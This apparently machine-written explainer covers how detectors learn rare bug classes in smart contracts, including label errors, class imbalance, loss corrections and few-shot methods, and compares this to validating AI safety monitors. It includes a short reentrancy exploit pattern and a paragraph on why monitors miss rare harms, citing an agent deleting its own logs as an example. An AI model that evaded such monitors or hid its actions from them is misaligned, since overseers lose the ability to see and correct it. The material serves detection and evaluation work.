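# Detecting rare failure classes from few labelled examples: smart-contract bug detectors and the validation of AI safety monitors

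## Smart-contract bugs, their labels and the scores given to detectors

Blockchain security and AI safety both use detectors that must recognise kinds of failure for which their developers have very few examples. Blockchain security researchers train models to find bugs in smart contracts, but for many types of bug they have fewer than fifty labelled contracts for training and testing. AI developers use monitors to catch harmful requests, outputs and actions by AI systems, some of which have hardly ever occurred. In both fields, a detector can have a good overall score even though nobody knows how well it detects the rare types. Smart contracts are easier to study because many of their datasets are public, so anyone can count the examples of each type.

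### Smart contracts and three of their bugs

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and keep synchronized. It runs when someone sends it a transaction. The most widely used platform is Ethereum, whose currency is ether. Programmers usually write contracts in Solidity, which a compiler turns into bytecode, the low-level instructions that Ethereum's computers execute. Contracts hold and move money for uses such as exchanges and auctions. Rizzo, Ressi and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Machine Learning Techniques for Ethereum Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* that nobody can edit the code once it is on a public blockchain. A programmer who finds a bug later therefore cannot fix it directly. The usual workaround is a proxy, a contract that keeps its address but forwards every call to a second contract, which the owner can replace.

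Smart-contract bugs can cause large losses. In 2016 an attacker took ether then worth about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO, and the Ethereum blockchain split as a result. The security firm NCC Group (2018), which gives that figure, also lists bugs in the Parity wallet that let attackers steal more than 150,000 ether and later locked up another 513,774. For 2024, the trade outlet Cyber Security News put losses at $1.42 billion over 149 incidents. Access control flaws accounted for $953 million of that, and reentrancy, the type of bug exploited in The DAO, for $35 million.

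Reentrancy takes only a few lines of code:

```solidity
mapping(address => uint) balances;

function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");  // pays first
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;                          // records it afterwards
}
```

Suppose the contract holds ten ether, one of which belongs to the attacker. The attacker, itself a contract, calls `withdraw`. The function looks up the attacker's balance, finds one ether and pays it out. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can trigger code in that contract, and the attacker's code calls `withdraw` again. The first call has not reached its last line, so the recorded balance is still one ether, and the function pays again. This can repeat until all ten ether are gone. Moving the last line above the payment prevents this. In some variants, the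 attacker re-enters through a different function or contract, as RareSkills' *Smart contract security* explains, so a single class name covers several patterns of code.

One of the less common bugs is delegatecall to an untrusted callee, also called dangerous delegatecall. SecureLayer7's *What is a delegatecall vulnerability* explains that the `delegatecall` instruction runs another contract's code on the caller's own stored data and under the caller's identity. Proxies depend on this instruction to forward calls to other contracts. If an attacker can choose the address that a proxy forwards to, the attacker's code can name a new owner or send away the proxy's balance. The fix is mostly to check who is calling. In the corrected proxy in OWASP's security catalogue entry *SCWE 005*, only the owner can change the target address, and must wait a day between changes.

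The other is the unprotected self-destruct. Solidity has an instruction, `selfdestruct`, that sends all of a contract's ether to a given address and, for most of Ethereum's history, also erased the contract's code. If a programmer puts it in a function that doesn't check who is calling, anyone can trigger it. A similar flaw locked up the 513,774 ether in the Parity wallets. A user became the owner of a library contract that many wallets called through `delegatecall`, then destroyed the library.

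### Two lists of bug classes

Most datasets sort bugs by one of two lists. One is the Decentralized Application Security Project (DASP), which NCC Group launched in 2018. It has nine named classes: reentrancy, access control, arithmetic (a number exceeds its maximum size and wraps around), unchecked low-level calls (a contract sends money without checking whether the payment failed), denial of service, bad randomness, front running (someone sees a pending transaction and gets another in ahead of it), time manipulation and short addresses. A tenth class, "unknown unknowns", covers everything else. In the blog post *Decentralized Application Security Project*, one of the list's makers described the ten as the "most damaging or surprising" bugs they had met in the wild or in audits, so the classes were not chosen for being common.

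The Smart Contract Weakness Classification (SWC) is finer-grained, with 37 numbered classes, including reentrancy (SWC-107), delegatecall to an untrusted callee (SWC-112) and unprotected self-destruct (SWC-106). Its makers modelled it on the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue for ordinary software, according to Consensys Diligence's *All smart contract security issues in one place* (2019). Some entries are hardly security bugs. *A Comparative Evaluation of Automated Analysis Tools for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2023) gives "Code With No Effects" and "Outdated Compiler Version" as examples of entries about code quality.

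Both lists are out of date. DASP last changed in 2018, and the maintainers of the SWC Registry warn that they have not thoroughly updated it since 2020 and that it may have "crucial omissions". When Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023) collected 9,154 weaknesses from 1,199 audit reports for *DAppSCAN*, 82% fitted no SWC class. Many of those were suggestions for tidier code, but others were logic faults specific to one project, which the labels of an SWC-trained detector do not cover.

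### Where the labels come from

To train or test a detector, researchers need contracts labelled to show whether they contain a given bug. The label can come from a person who has read the code, from an analysis tool, or from whoever deliberately inserted the bug.

Labelling bugs by reading is slow. Zheng and colleagues needed 22 people and 44 person-months, even though they worked from reports that professional auditors had already written. Salzano, Antenucci and colleagues built a set of 2,182 contracts with the faulty lines marked by hand, which took an estimated five minutes per contract (*An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts*, 2026).

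Readers also disagree, partly because hardly any bug has a precise definition that everyone accepts. Di Angelo and Salzer (2023), in *Consolidation of Ground Truth Sets for Weakness Detection in Smart Contracts*, merged thirteen sets whose makers had checked the contracts by hand or inserted the bugs themselves. About 2,100 labels overlapped with a label in another set, and 458 of them conflicted. Some conflicts came from differing definitions and others from mistakes. The two researchers then re-read 80 labels picked at random and found that 11 were wrong. The errors were unevenly spread, with four of them among the sample's 11 delegatecall labels, which all came from one source. Eleven labels is a small sample, but the merged collection has only 33 positive cases of delegatecall, so a few wrong labels can change what a model learns and how it scores.

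A "safe" label can be wrong too. ZEUS is an older set of 1,524 contracts. Its makers reported checking every contract by hand, but when Salzano and colleagues re-read 231 of the contracts labelled "safe", they found bugs in 49.

Analysis tools search a contract's code for patterns specified by the tools' programmers, or work through the paths the program can take. They label contracts with little effort, but often badly. In *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Durieux, Abreu and their co-workers (2019) ran nine tools on nearly every Ethereum contract with public source code. Together, the tools flagged 97% of the contracts. On a small set of contracts with 115 known bugs, they found 48.

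A common remedy is to accept a label only when several tools agree, but this helps less than one would hope. In a sample of 2,737 contracts, Salzano and colleagues counted 570 in which at least two tools reported reentrancy. They then read 1,500 of those 2,737 contracts and nearly 700 from two other collections, and marked 91 cases of reentrancy in all. One reason to expect this, according to di Angelo and Salzer, is that many tools descend from a common ancestor or share components, so they make the same mistakes and can outnumber a tool that is right.

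The location of a deliberately inserted bug is certain. SolidiFI, a dataset of contracts with inserted bugs, has 350 labels across seven bug types. Salzano and colleagues excluded it from their study because, they argued, inserted bugs are separate from the surrounding contract's logic and may not resemble programmers' real mistakes. The host contracts may also contain other, unlabelled bugs.

### How many examples each class has

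SmartBugs Curated is a collection of mostly short contracts with known bugs that tool builders have used as a benchmark for years. Its first version had 69 contracts. *SmartBugs* (Ferreira, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger version whose categories add up to 142 contracts, although the printed total is 143.

| Category | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 17 | 17 |
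| Arithmetic | 14 | 14 |
| Bad randomness | 8 | 8 |
| Denial of service | 6 | 6 |
| Front running | 4 | 4 |
| Reentrancy | 7 | 31 |
| Short addresses | 1 | 1 |
| Time manipulation | 4 | 5 |
| Unchecked low-level calls | 5 | 53 |
| Other | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **69** | **142** |

The collection doubled, but 72 of the 73 new contracts went to two categories, and seven categories did not grow. If a class with fewer than fifty labelled positive cases counts as rare, every class in the first version was rare, and all but unchecked low-level calls were still rare in the later one.

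Larger collections follow the same pattern. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts* (Sardenberg, Busson and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 vulnerable contracts from the audit-report data of Zheng and colleagues. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Machine Learning for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hossain, Altarawneh and Roberts, 2025) used 2,217 contracts with four bug types.

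| Collection | Reentrancy | Delegatecall | Self-destruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| di Angelo and Salzer, thirteen sets merged | 354 | 33 | 7 |
| Zheng and colleagues, audit reports | 138 | 12 | 3 |
| Sardenberg and colleagues, 200 vulnerable contracts | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 2,217 contracts | 1,218 | 97 | not a class |

In the audit-report data, 27 of the 37 SWC classes have fewer than fifty cases, and three of those have none. In the set of 2,217 contracts, even the smallest class, delegatecall, has 97 examples, while integer overflow has 590 and timestamp dependency has 312. But Hossain and colleagues kept only about a tenth of the contracts for testing, so a class with more than fifty examples in the dataset can still be rare in the test set, which has only ten cases of delegatecall.

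The four counts add up to 2,217, so the set has no clean contracts. A model trained on it learns to tell one bug from another, which is easier than telling buggy code from sound code. Every contract in SmartBugs Curated also has a bug, so Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *When ChatGPT Meets Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, had to use contracts with other bugs as the negative cases for each class.

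Many classes stay this small partly because some bugs are rare in deployed code. Unprotected self-destruct turned up three times in 682 audited projects. Even reentrancy may be uncommon outside research collections. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) lists four findings of reentrancy and 89 of poor data validation. Reentrancy has many more examples in research collections partly because researchers are interested in it. Zheng and colleagues looked at twenty tools from leading conferences and found that eleven could detect reentrancy, while 23 of the 37 SWC classes had no tool. People build datasets to test tools, so the classes with no tool get few labels.

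Other bugs are hard to label. Front running depends on what transactions other people send at the same moment, and a flaw that arises between several contracts may not be visible in any one of them. Salzano and colleagues found no cases of front running, bad randomness or short addresses when they required two tools to agree, but human readers then found some in the same sample.

Labels can also be missing because a bug class was named only recently. In price manipulation, for example, an attacker distorts the price that a contract reads and then trades on it. Neither DASP nor SWC has a class for this bug, so the older collections sorted by those lists contain no labels for it, even if some of their contracts have it.

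Finally, a change in the language can remove a bug. Before version 0.4.22 of Solidity, a contract's set-up function had to have the same name as the contract, and a typing error turned it into an ordinary function that anyone could call. The audit reports contain three examples. The current compiler also largely prevents arithmetic bugs. Under version 0.7.6, adding 250 and 250 in an eight-bit number gives 244, but since version 0.8.0 the program stops with an error. Old contracts stay on the blockchain and fill the datasets, so arithmetic is still the best-covered class in Salzano and colleagues' data, with 1,405 of the 3,381 bugs they marked.

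### From code to verdict

Rizzo and colleagues tried six representations of each program as input to learned detectors: the Solidity text, two forms of bytecode, the bytecode's instructions in readable form (PUSH, JUMP and so on), a tree of the code's grammatical structure, and a graph of the order in which its instructions can run.

The detector then converts the program into numbers. One simple method counts terms and gives more weight to those that are frequent in this contract and unusual in others. Rizzo and colleagues kept 256 such numbers for each contract. Another method uses a neural network such as CodeBERT, already trained on large amounts of code, to compute numbers from small pieces of the text. A final layer uses weights to combine the numbers into a score for each bug class. Training adjusts the weights so that contracts labelled with a bug class get a high score for that class.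 The detector flags every class whose score is above a chosen threshold, often 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Little of this works well without enough labels. Rizzo and colleagues began with the merged collection of di Angelo and Salzer and got poor results. They then trained on its component sets one at a time, and on some the models did barely better than guessing.

A user can search a contract for bugs with a general-purpose language model, without training it, by pasting in the contract and naming the bug classes. Testing the model still requires labels, and the results depend on which contracts are used. Salzano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in this way. Averaged over the bug classes, it found 48% of the labelled bugs in SmartBugs Curated but 3% of those in 400 contracts from the live blockchain.

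A safety monitor does a comparable job for an AI system. It may be a classifier that reads users' requests, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, or a second language model that reads outputs and actions. It flags what looks harmful, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or an agent deleting the logs of its own work. Positive cases can be scarce for monitors too. Some harms have seldom or never happened in use, some take a specialist to tell apart from legitimate work, and developers may name a new one only after the first incident. Examples are also scarce for reasons that have no close match in smart contracts. Conversations with an AI system are usually private, whereas deployed contracts are public, and a company may be unwilling to share dangerous examples. A person misusing an AI system also wants to avoid detection, whereas a programmer generally wants the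 detector to find the bug.

### The scores

An invented test shows how the usual scores work. A detector reads 1,000 contracts, of which 90 have a reentrancy bug, ten others have a dangerous delegatecall, and 900 are clean. Each class is a separate yes-or-no question about all 1,000 contracts.

| Class | Has the bug, flagged | Has the bug, missed | Lacks the bug, flagged | Lacks the bug, passed |
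|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 81 | 9 | 27 | 883 |
| Delegatecall | 2 | 8 | 2 | 988 |
| Both pooled | 83 | 17 | 29 | 1,871 |

Recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags. It is 81 out of 90 (90%) for reentrancy and 2 out of 10 (20%) for delegatecall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, which is 81 out of 108 (75%) for reentrancy and 2 out of 4 (50%) for delegatecall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, which is 27 out of 910 (3%) for reentrancy and 2 out of 990 (0.2%) for delegatecall. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers recall too.

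F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It stays close to the lower of the two. Reentrancy gets 0.82 and delegatecall 0.29.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 96.4% for reentrancy and 99.0% for delegatecall, even though the detector misses eight out of ten delegatecall bugs. A detector that never flagged delegatecall would also get 99.0%, because the base rate, the share of positive cases among everything the detector sees, is 1% for delegatecall. The same thing happens with real tools. When Salzano and colleagues set arithmetic bugs aside, Maian had the highest accuracy in their comparison, 55%, with a recall of 0.4%. Slither had the highest recall, 68%, with an accuracy of 21%.

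High recall alone is also weak evidence that a detector works. Sardenberg and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model, whether each of 400 contracts was vulnerable, and half of them were. With the plainest prompt, its recall was 99% and its precision was 54%. These figures imply that it flagged about 166 of the 200 clean contracts, a false positive rate of 83%. Flagging every contract would have given 100% recall and 50% precision.

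Researchers mainly use two kinds of average to get one figure for several classes. A micro average pools all the cases before calculating the score. In the invented test, the micro recall is 83 out of 100, or 83%, which is close to the 90% for reentrancy because reentrancy supplies nine tenths of the positives. A macro average gives each class's score equal weight, so the macro recall is halfway between 90% and 20%, at 55%. Many papers also report a weighted average, which weights each class by its number of positive cases and so depends most on the common classes, as the micro average does.

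The macro average is the better guide to rare classes, but a very small class can distort it. GPT-4o's 48% on SmartBugs Curated is a macro average over nine classes. One of them, short addresses, has a single contract, which the model got right, so its recall for that class is 100%. Without that class, the average would be 41%.

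## What class imbalance does in training and what the usual corrections change

Averaging causes problems in training as well as in scoring. Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the detector's scores get further from the labels. Developers normally average the loss over all examples, so ten buggy contracts among a thousand have little influence on it. Most of the standard corrections come from image recognition. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, compared seven of them on ordinary software and found that none was best on every metric.

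### How the common cases dominate the loss

The usual loss is cross-entropy (CE). For one contract and one bug class, let p be the detector's score, read as the probability that the contract has the bug. Then

CE = −log(p) if the contract has the bug

CE = −log(1 − p) if it does not

A buggy contract costs 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. The training loss is the plain average over all N contracts:

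L = (sum of CE over all contracts) / N

Suppose a detector trains on 1,000 contracts, ten of which have a dangerous delegatecall, and starts by giving every contract a score of 0.5. The average loss is 0.69. The detector can cut this to 0.056 by giving every contract a score of 0.01, without learning anything about delegatecall.

Training reaches this shortcut quickly. When every contract gets the same score p, each contract without the bug pushes the network's raw output (before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1) down with strength p, and each contract with the bug pushes it up with strength 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the 990 contracts without the bug push down with a total strength of 495, and the ten with the bug push up with a total of 5. The two balance when 990p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.01, the base rate. All ten contracts with the bug then score far below a threshold of 0.5.

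Most of the remaining loss now comes from those ten contracts, so further training acts mainly on them. But a large network can reduce that loss by memorising them, which does not help it classify an eleventh.

### Copying and deleting examples

Over-sampling copies positive cases at random until both classes are the same size. In the example, each of the ten bugs would appear about 99 times, which has the same effect as multiplying its loss by 99. The copies add no information, and Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) warn in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* that copying makes memorising more likely. Copying also multiplies labelling errors, such as those di Angelo and Salzer found among delegatecall labels.

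One variant changes each copy slightly. Guo and colleagues used a language model to give local variables new, natural-looking names, so that each copy differs but still compiles. Blending two examples into a new one is common with other kinds of data but rarely produces valid code.

Under-sampling deletes negative cases until the two classes are the same size. In the example, it would leave twenty contracts, too few for a model to learn what sound code looks like.

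### Changing the loss

Mean false error averages the two classes separately and adds the results:

L = (sum of CE over buggy contracts) / N₁ + (sum of CE over the others) / N₀

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of contracts with and without the bug. This weighting gives both classes the same total weight, so one buggy contract counts as much as 99 without the bug. Over-sampling has the same effect, but training then has to process the extra copies.

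Class-balanced loss is a milder version. Cui and colleagues reasoned that in a large class, a new example often nearly repeats an old one and so deserves less weight. Suppose a class has N distinct kinds of example, and the examples so far cover E of them. The next example is new with probability 1 − E/N. Adding examples one at a time gives the "effective number" for n examples:

Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), where β = (N − 1)/N

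The method then divides each example's loss by the effective number of its class. With β = 0, every example keeps its ordinary weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach those of mean false error. Guo and colleagues used β = 0.9999. For classes of 10 and 990, this gives almost the same weights as mean false error. For classes of 56 and 17,070, the sizes in one of their datasets, a positive case weighs about 147 times as much as a negative one, compared with 305 times under mean false error. Nobody knows N for a real bug class, so developers choose one β for all classes.

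Focal loss ignores class sizes and reduces the weight of whatever the detector already gets right. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for programs that check up to 100,000 places in an image, only a few of which contain an object. Each empty place adds little to the loss, but together they swamp the objects. The formula is

FL = −(1 − q)^γ × log(q)

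where q is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example with q = 0.9 has a hundredth of its ordinary loss, while one with q = 0.5 or less keeps at least a quarter. Rare cases benefit because they are usually the ones the detector gets wrong. But a mislabelled contract also looks like a hard case, and Cui and colleagues note that methods of this kind can concentrate on such errors.

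The different losses lead to different shortcuts. For the 1,000 contracts, these are the scores that a detector would settle on if it knew nothing about the bug and gave every contract the same score:

| Training method | Score for every contract |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.01 |
| Over-sampling, under-sampling or mean false error | 0.50 |
| Class-balanced loss, β = 0.9999 | 0.49 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2, no class weights | 0.15 |

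With a starting point near 0.5, slight evidence of a bug is enough to cross the usual threshold, so recall and false alarms should both rise. With focal loss alone, the detector is less likely to flag a contract, and in practice Lin and colleagues combined it with class weights. After any of these corrections, a score of 0.5 no longer means an even chance that the contract has the bug.

Threshold moving leaves training unchanged and adjusts the cut-off afterwards. The developer tries many thresholds on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) and keeps the one with the best result. If the detector estimates probabilities well, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 has the same effect as giving each bug 99 times the weight. The method cannot help if the detector ranks buggy contracts below clean ones. If the validation set contains very few buggy contracts, the choice of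 threshold also depends on a handful of cases.

### Seven corrections on nine sets of C functions

Guo and colleagues tried these corrections on nine sets of C functions, not smart contracts, from projects such as the video player VLC. The detector only had to decide whether a function was vulnerable, not identify the bug. Three sets had almost as many vulnerable functions as secure ones, or more. The other six had between 8 and 305 secure functions for each vulnerable one. They trained two older code models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, with each correction, using a single random seed.

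Asterisk, a set from a telephone program, has 56 vulnerable functions among 17,126. Without any correction, CodeBERT had an accuracy of 99.77% on the test functions but found only four of the nine vulnerable ones. Passing every function would have given about 99.65%. The average loss was 3.75 for a vulnerable function and almost zero for a secure one. The published percentages imply these counts:

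| Correction | CodeBERT: found, of 9 | CodeBERT: false alarms | GraphCodeBERT: found, of 9 | GraphCodeBERT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Over-sampling | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Over-sampling, variables renamed | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Under-sampling | 0 | unknown | 0 | unknown |
| Mean false error | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Class-balanced loss | 6 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Focal loss | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
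| Threshold moving | 0 | unknown | 3 | 0 |

Over-sampling raised CodeBERT's count from four to six of the nine functions, a difference that could easily be chance, and with GraphCodeBERT it produced only false alarms. Across all the sets, over-sampling most often had the best F1, while focal loss tended to have the best precision, and mean false error and class-balanced loss the best recall. Under-sampling performed worst overall.

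In the exceptions, corrections made CodeBERT miss nearly all the vulnerable functions. In the VLC set, it found six of seven without any correction and none with mean false error, class-balanced loss or focal loss. In a set from the video program FFmpeg, focal loss raised its precision from 57% to 88% but cut its recall from 62% to 4%, which left the detector of little use. Imbalance cannot explain that drop, because the classes in the FFmpeg set were nearly equal.

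Threshold moving also failed on that FFmpeg set, finding none of the roughly 750 vulnerable test functions. Guo and colleagues blame differences between the validation and test functions. That explanation is hard to believe for a random split of a set this large, and a mistake in how they chose the threshold seems at least as likely. Their results are therefore weak evidence against threshold moving.

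Some failures came from missing examples, which re-weighting cannot supply. In a dataset from the chat program Pidgin, CodeBERT kept missing a function with an overflow bug under several of the corrections, because the training and validation functions contained no bug of that type. Few-shot methods try to address this problem by carrying over knowledge from other classes.

Bu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a clearer gain for smart contracts in *Enhancing Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection in DApps Leveraging Fine-Tuned LLM*. They fine-tuned two language models on contracts from 215 real projects, and over-sampling raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.83 for one and from 0.70 to 0.82 for the other. But they do not describe how they split the contracts into training and test sets. If they copied contracts before the split, the same contract could be in both sets.

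Their result for price manipulation is also inconsistent. They collected 23 contracts with this bug and report 97% precision for one model. With at most 23 correct flags, precision would be 100% if there were no false alarms and at most 96% if there were any. The figure therefore cannot come from counting each contract once.

### BreachT5 and its dataset

In *BreachT5*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Nguyen (2025) trained smart-contract detectors with a weighted focal loss and published the results for each class. The dataset, BCCC-SCsVul-2024, has 111,897 entries in eleven bug classes and one class of secure contracts. HajiHosseinKhani (2024) built it for another thesis, *A Novel Vulnerable Smart Contracts Profiling Method Based on Advanced Genetic Algorithm*, by merging existing collections.

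According to York University's page on the dataset, *Smart Contracts Vulnerabilities (BCCC-SCsVuls-2024)*, its creators removed duplicates. But Nguyen found only 67,474 different contracts, because a contract with several bugs appeared once for each bug. Without the repeats, the smallest class shrank by exactly half, from 1,918 entries to 959, as if every contract in it had been listed twice.

Duplicates can inflate test scores. *A Comparative Study of Machine and Deep Learning Approaches for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Alhayani, Gwad and colleagues, 2025) kept all 111,897 entries and split them at random, so copies of one contract could end up in both the training and test sets. It also merged the eleven bug classes into one, so its accuracy figures don't show how well the models detect any single bug. The best accuracy was 90.45%, compared with 76% for calling every entry vulnerable.

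Nguyen removed the duplicates before splitting the data. Both detectors started from CodeT5+, a language model already trained on other programming languages, in versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters. The loss gave rarer classes larger weights, from 1.45 for reentrancy to 10.64 for the smallest class. Nguyen first used these weights with ordinary cross-entropy, but the detector sometimes stopped flagging certain rare classes. Adding the focal term, with γ = 1.5, solved this.

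The larger model had a higher micro-F1 than the smaller one, 0.612 against 0.591, but a lower macro-F1, 0.496 against 0.511. It did better on secure contracts and the four most common bugs but worse on six of the seven less common ones, so anyone choosing by micro-F1 would pick the weaker model for most of the less common bugs.

BreachT5 is a weighted vote between the two models, and Nguyen attributes its macro-F1 of 0.556 to combining them. But the vote used a separate threshold for each class, while the single models used one threshold for all classes, so some of the gain may come from threshold moving. The thesis does not report results for the single models with separate thresholds.

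### Rarity and difficulty

The smaller model's results show that the number of labels is a poor guide to recall:

| Bug class, as named by Nguyen | Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 17,698 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Integer overflow and underflow | 16,740 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Denial of service, block gas limit | 12,394 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Delegatecall to untrusted callee | 11,131 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
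| Insufficient gas griefing | 6,879 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Denial of service, failed call | 5,154 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Weak randomness | 3,604 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Transaction order dependence | 3,562 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Unchecked return value | 3,229 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Block values as randomness | 2,674 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Unprotected ether withdrawal | 959 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Unprotected ether withdrawal has perfect recall despite having the fewest labels, while transaction order dependence has nearly four times as many labels and a recall of 0.28. The heavier weight on the smallest class probably helped, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because block values as randomness had the second-highest weight and a recall of only 0.35. All of these classes have far more than fifty positive cases, so the table cannot show what happens with ten or twenty.

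Nguyen attributes the differences to textual cues in the code. Code that pays out ether contains recognisable phrases such as `msg.sender.transfer`. An unbounded loop, which can use up a transaction's computing allowance, also has a recognisable shape. For a delegatecall, the nearby code may not show who controls the target address. This explanation would also fit transaction order dependence, the weakness behind front running, because the code does not show other people's transactions.

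It fits the smallest class less well. The test set should contain about 106 contracts of this class, so perfect recall with a precision of 0.68 means only about fifty false alarms among more than 7,000 other contracts. Sound contracts also routinely pay ether to the caller, so a detector that relied on withdrawal phrases would probably have raised many more.

The labels may not refer to withdrawals. The dataset calls the class "WeakAccessMod", which HajiHosseinKhani links to functions that are public when they should not be. Nguyen treated this as an exact match for unprotected ether withdrawal. The "delegatecall" class is the dataset's "CallToUnknown", which Nguyen rates as an 85% match. This may be why the class has 11,131 labels here but 33 in the merged collection of di Angelo and Salzer. Salzano and colleagues point out that the labels apply to whole contracts, not lines, so a reader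 cannot look up which code led to a label.

A comparison with the analysis tool Slither gives stronger reason to suspect an artefact, meaning an accidental feature of the data that predicts the label. Slither could compile only 5,172 of 7,440 test contracts, and none of those had the smallest class's label. If failures had been evenly spread, about seventy of that class's contracts would have compiled. The gas-limit class made up only 0.8% of the compiled contracts, compared with 18.5% of a sample that Nguyen drew to match the full dataset. These are the two classes with a recall of 1.00. Their contracts evidently share something besides the bug, perhaps an old version of Solidity or a common source, and a detector could learn to recognise that.

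Results for two common classes support the same conclusion. BreachT5's F1 falls from 0.83 on the full test set to 0.18 on the contracts that Slither could compile for reentrancy, and from 0.77 to 0.10 for delegatecall. Both bugs are less frequent among the compiled contracts, which lowers precision, but not nearly enough to explain these drops. The gas-limit class is a counterexample, because BreachT5 still has an F1 of 0.94 on the roughly forty such contracts that compiled.

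The macro-F1 on this subset is lower, at 0.371, partly because the subset has no examples of unprotected ether withdrawal and the calculation gave that class a score of zero. Nguyen attributes part of the fall to the loss of "harder classes" such as this one, but it was one of the easiest. Without it, the macro-F1 is 0.405 on the subset and 0.521 on the full test set, so worse detection of the other eleven classes accounts for the rest of the fall.

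Near-copies could also have raised the scores. Nguyen describes removing duplicates before stripping comments and licence notices, and the training, validation and test sets still add up to 67,474. Two contracts that differed only in their comments could therefore have become identical and ended up in different sets.

HajiHosseinKhani's own detector, which uses counts and other measurements of the code instead of its text, had a recall of 0.66 on WeakAccessMod and 0.51 on the denial-of-service class, where Nguyen's model had 1.00. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in design, but it gives little support to Nguyen's view that some bugs are "intrinsically" easier to detect. A more direct check would be to repair the bug in contracts that BreachT5 flags and run the model again. If it still flagged them, it would be responding to something other than the bug.

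## Learning a bug class from a handful of examples

Re-weighting gives the few positive cases more influence but adds no information about the bug. Few-shot methods add information from other bug classes, unlabelled code, contracts in another programming language, or a language model's existing knowledge of security. The few labelled contracts are then needed only to connect that information to the new class. In several papers on few-shot detection for smart contracts, however, the "new" class had hundreds or thousands of positive cases.

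### Comparing a contract with an average example

A prototype method uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each contract into a list of numbers (a vector). Developers train it beforehand on other bug classes, so that contracts with the same bug get similar vectors. To add a class, they encode the few examples they have and average the vectors to get the class's prototype. A new contract gets the class of the nearest prototype, with no further training.

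Here is an invented case with five examples and vectors of two numbers (real encoders use hundreds):

| Contract | Label | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delegatecall | (6, 2) |
| B | Delegatecall | (7, 4) |
| C | Delegatecall | (8, 3) |
| D | Clean | (1, 2) |
| E | Clean | (3, 4) |

The delegatecall prototype is the average of A, B and C, which is (7, 3). The clean prototype is the average of D and E, which is (2, 3). For a new contract at (5, 5), the distances are

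to delegatecall: √((5 − 7)² + (5 − 3)²) = √8 ≈ 2.8

to clean: √((5 − 2)² + (5 − 3)²) = √13 ≈ 3.6

so the method flags it. A common way to get a probability is to weigh e⁻⁸ against e⁻¹³, using the squared distances, which gives 99.3% for delegatecall. The figure would be the same if each prototype came from five hundred examples, so it does not reflect how little evidence there is.

One wrong label can change which contracts the method flags. Suppose C were a clean contract at (2, 3) mislabelled as delegatecall. The delegatecall prototype would move to (5, 3). A clean contract at (4, 3) would then be 1 away from the delegatecall prototype and 2 away from the clean one, so the method would flag it. With the original C, those distances were 3 and 2, so the method did not flag it. Mislabelling is a realistic worry for delegatecall, where di Angelo and Salzer found four wrong labels in a sample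 of 11.

The method also fails when one class name covers different patterns of code, as with reentrancy. If half the examples lay near (7, 3) and half near (−3, 3), their average would be (2, 3), where the clean prototype is.

Much depends on the encoder. One way to train it is contrastive learning, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VulFewShot*, applied to flaws in ordinary software. For an example i and another example j of the same type, the loss is

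−log( exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / sum over all other examples k of exp(sᵢₖ/τ) )

where s is the similarity of two vectors and τ, here 0.1, controls how strongly the closest examples count. The loss falls when examples of the same type move together and examples of different types move apart. Wu and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.7 and ordinary cross-entropy a weight of 0.3, and kept an ordinary final layer instead of prototypes.

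Wu and colleagues' data had 41,660 flawed pieces of code in 40 types, the largest with 17,872 samples and the smallest with six. On the 14 types with fewer than eighty samples, contrastive training raised the average F1 from 90.7% to 95.1% for their weakest network, but only from 94.8% to 95.2% for one of the strongest. Scores were also least stable on these small types. Wu and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn. For the stronger network, trained without the contrastive loss, the standard deviation of F1 over the ten rounds averaged 17 points for small types and 1.5 points for large ones. A type with six samples has at most one test sample in each round, so its score varies widely between rounds.

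The gains were larger on a second, more balanced version of the data, which Wu and colleagues built by copying samples at random until every type had at least ten. For the smallest types, copies of the same sample could therefore be in both the training and test sets.

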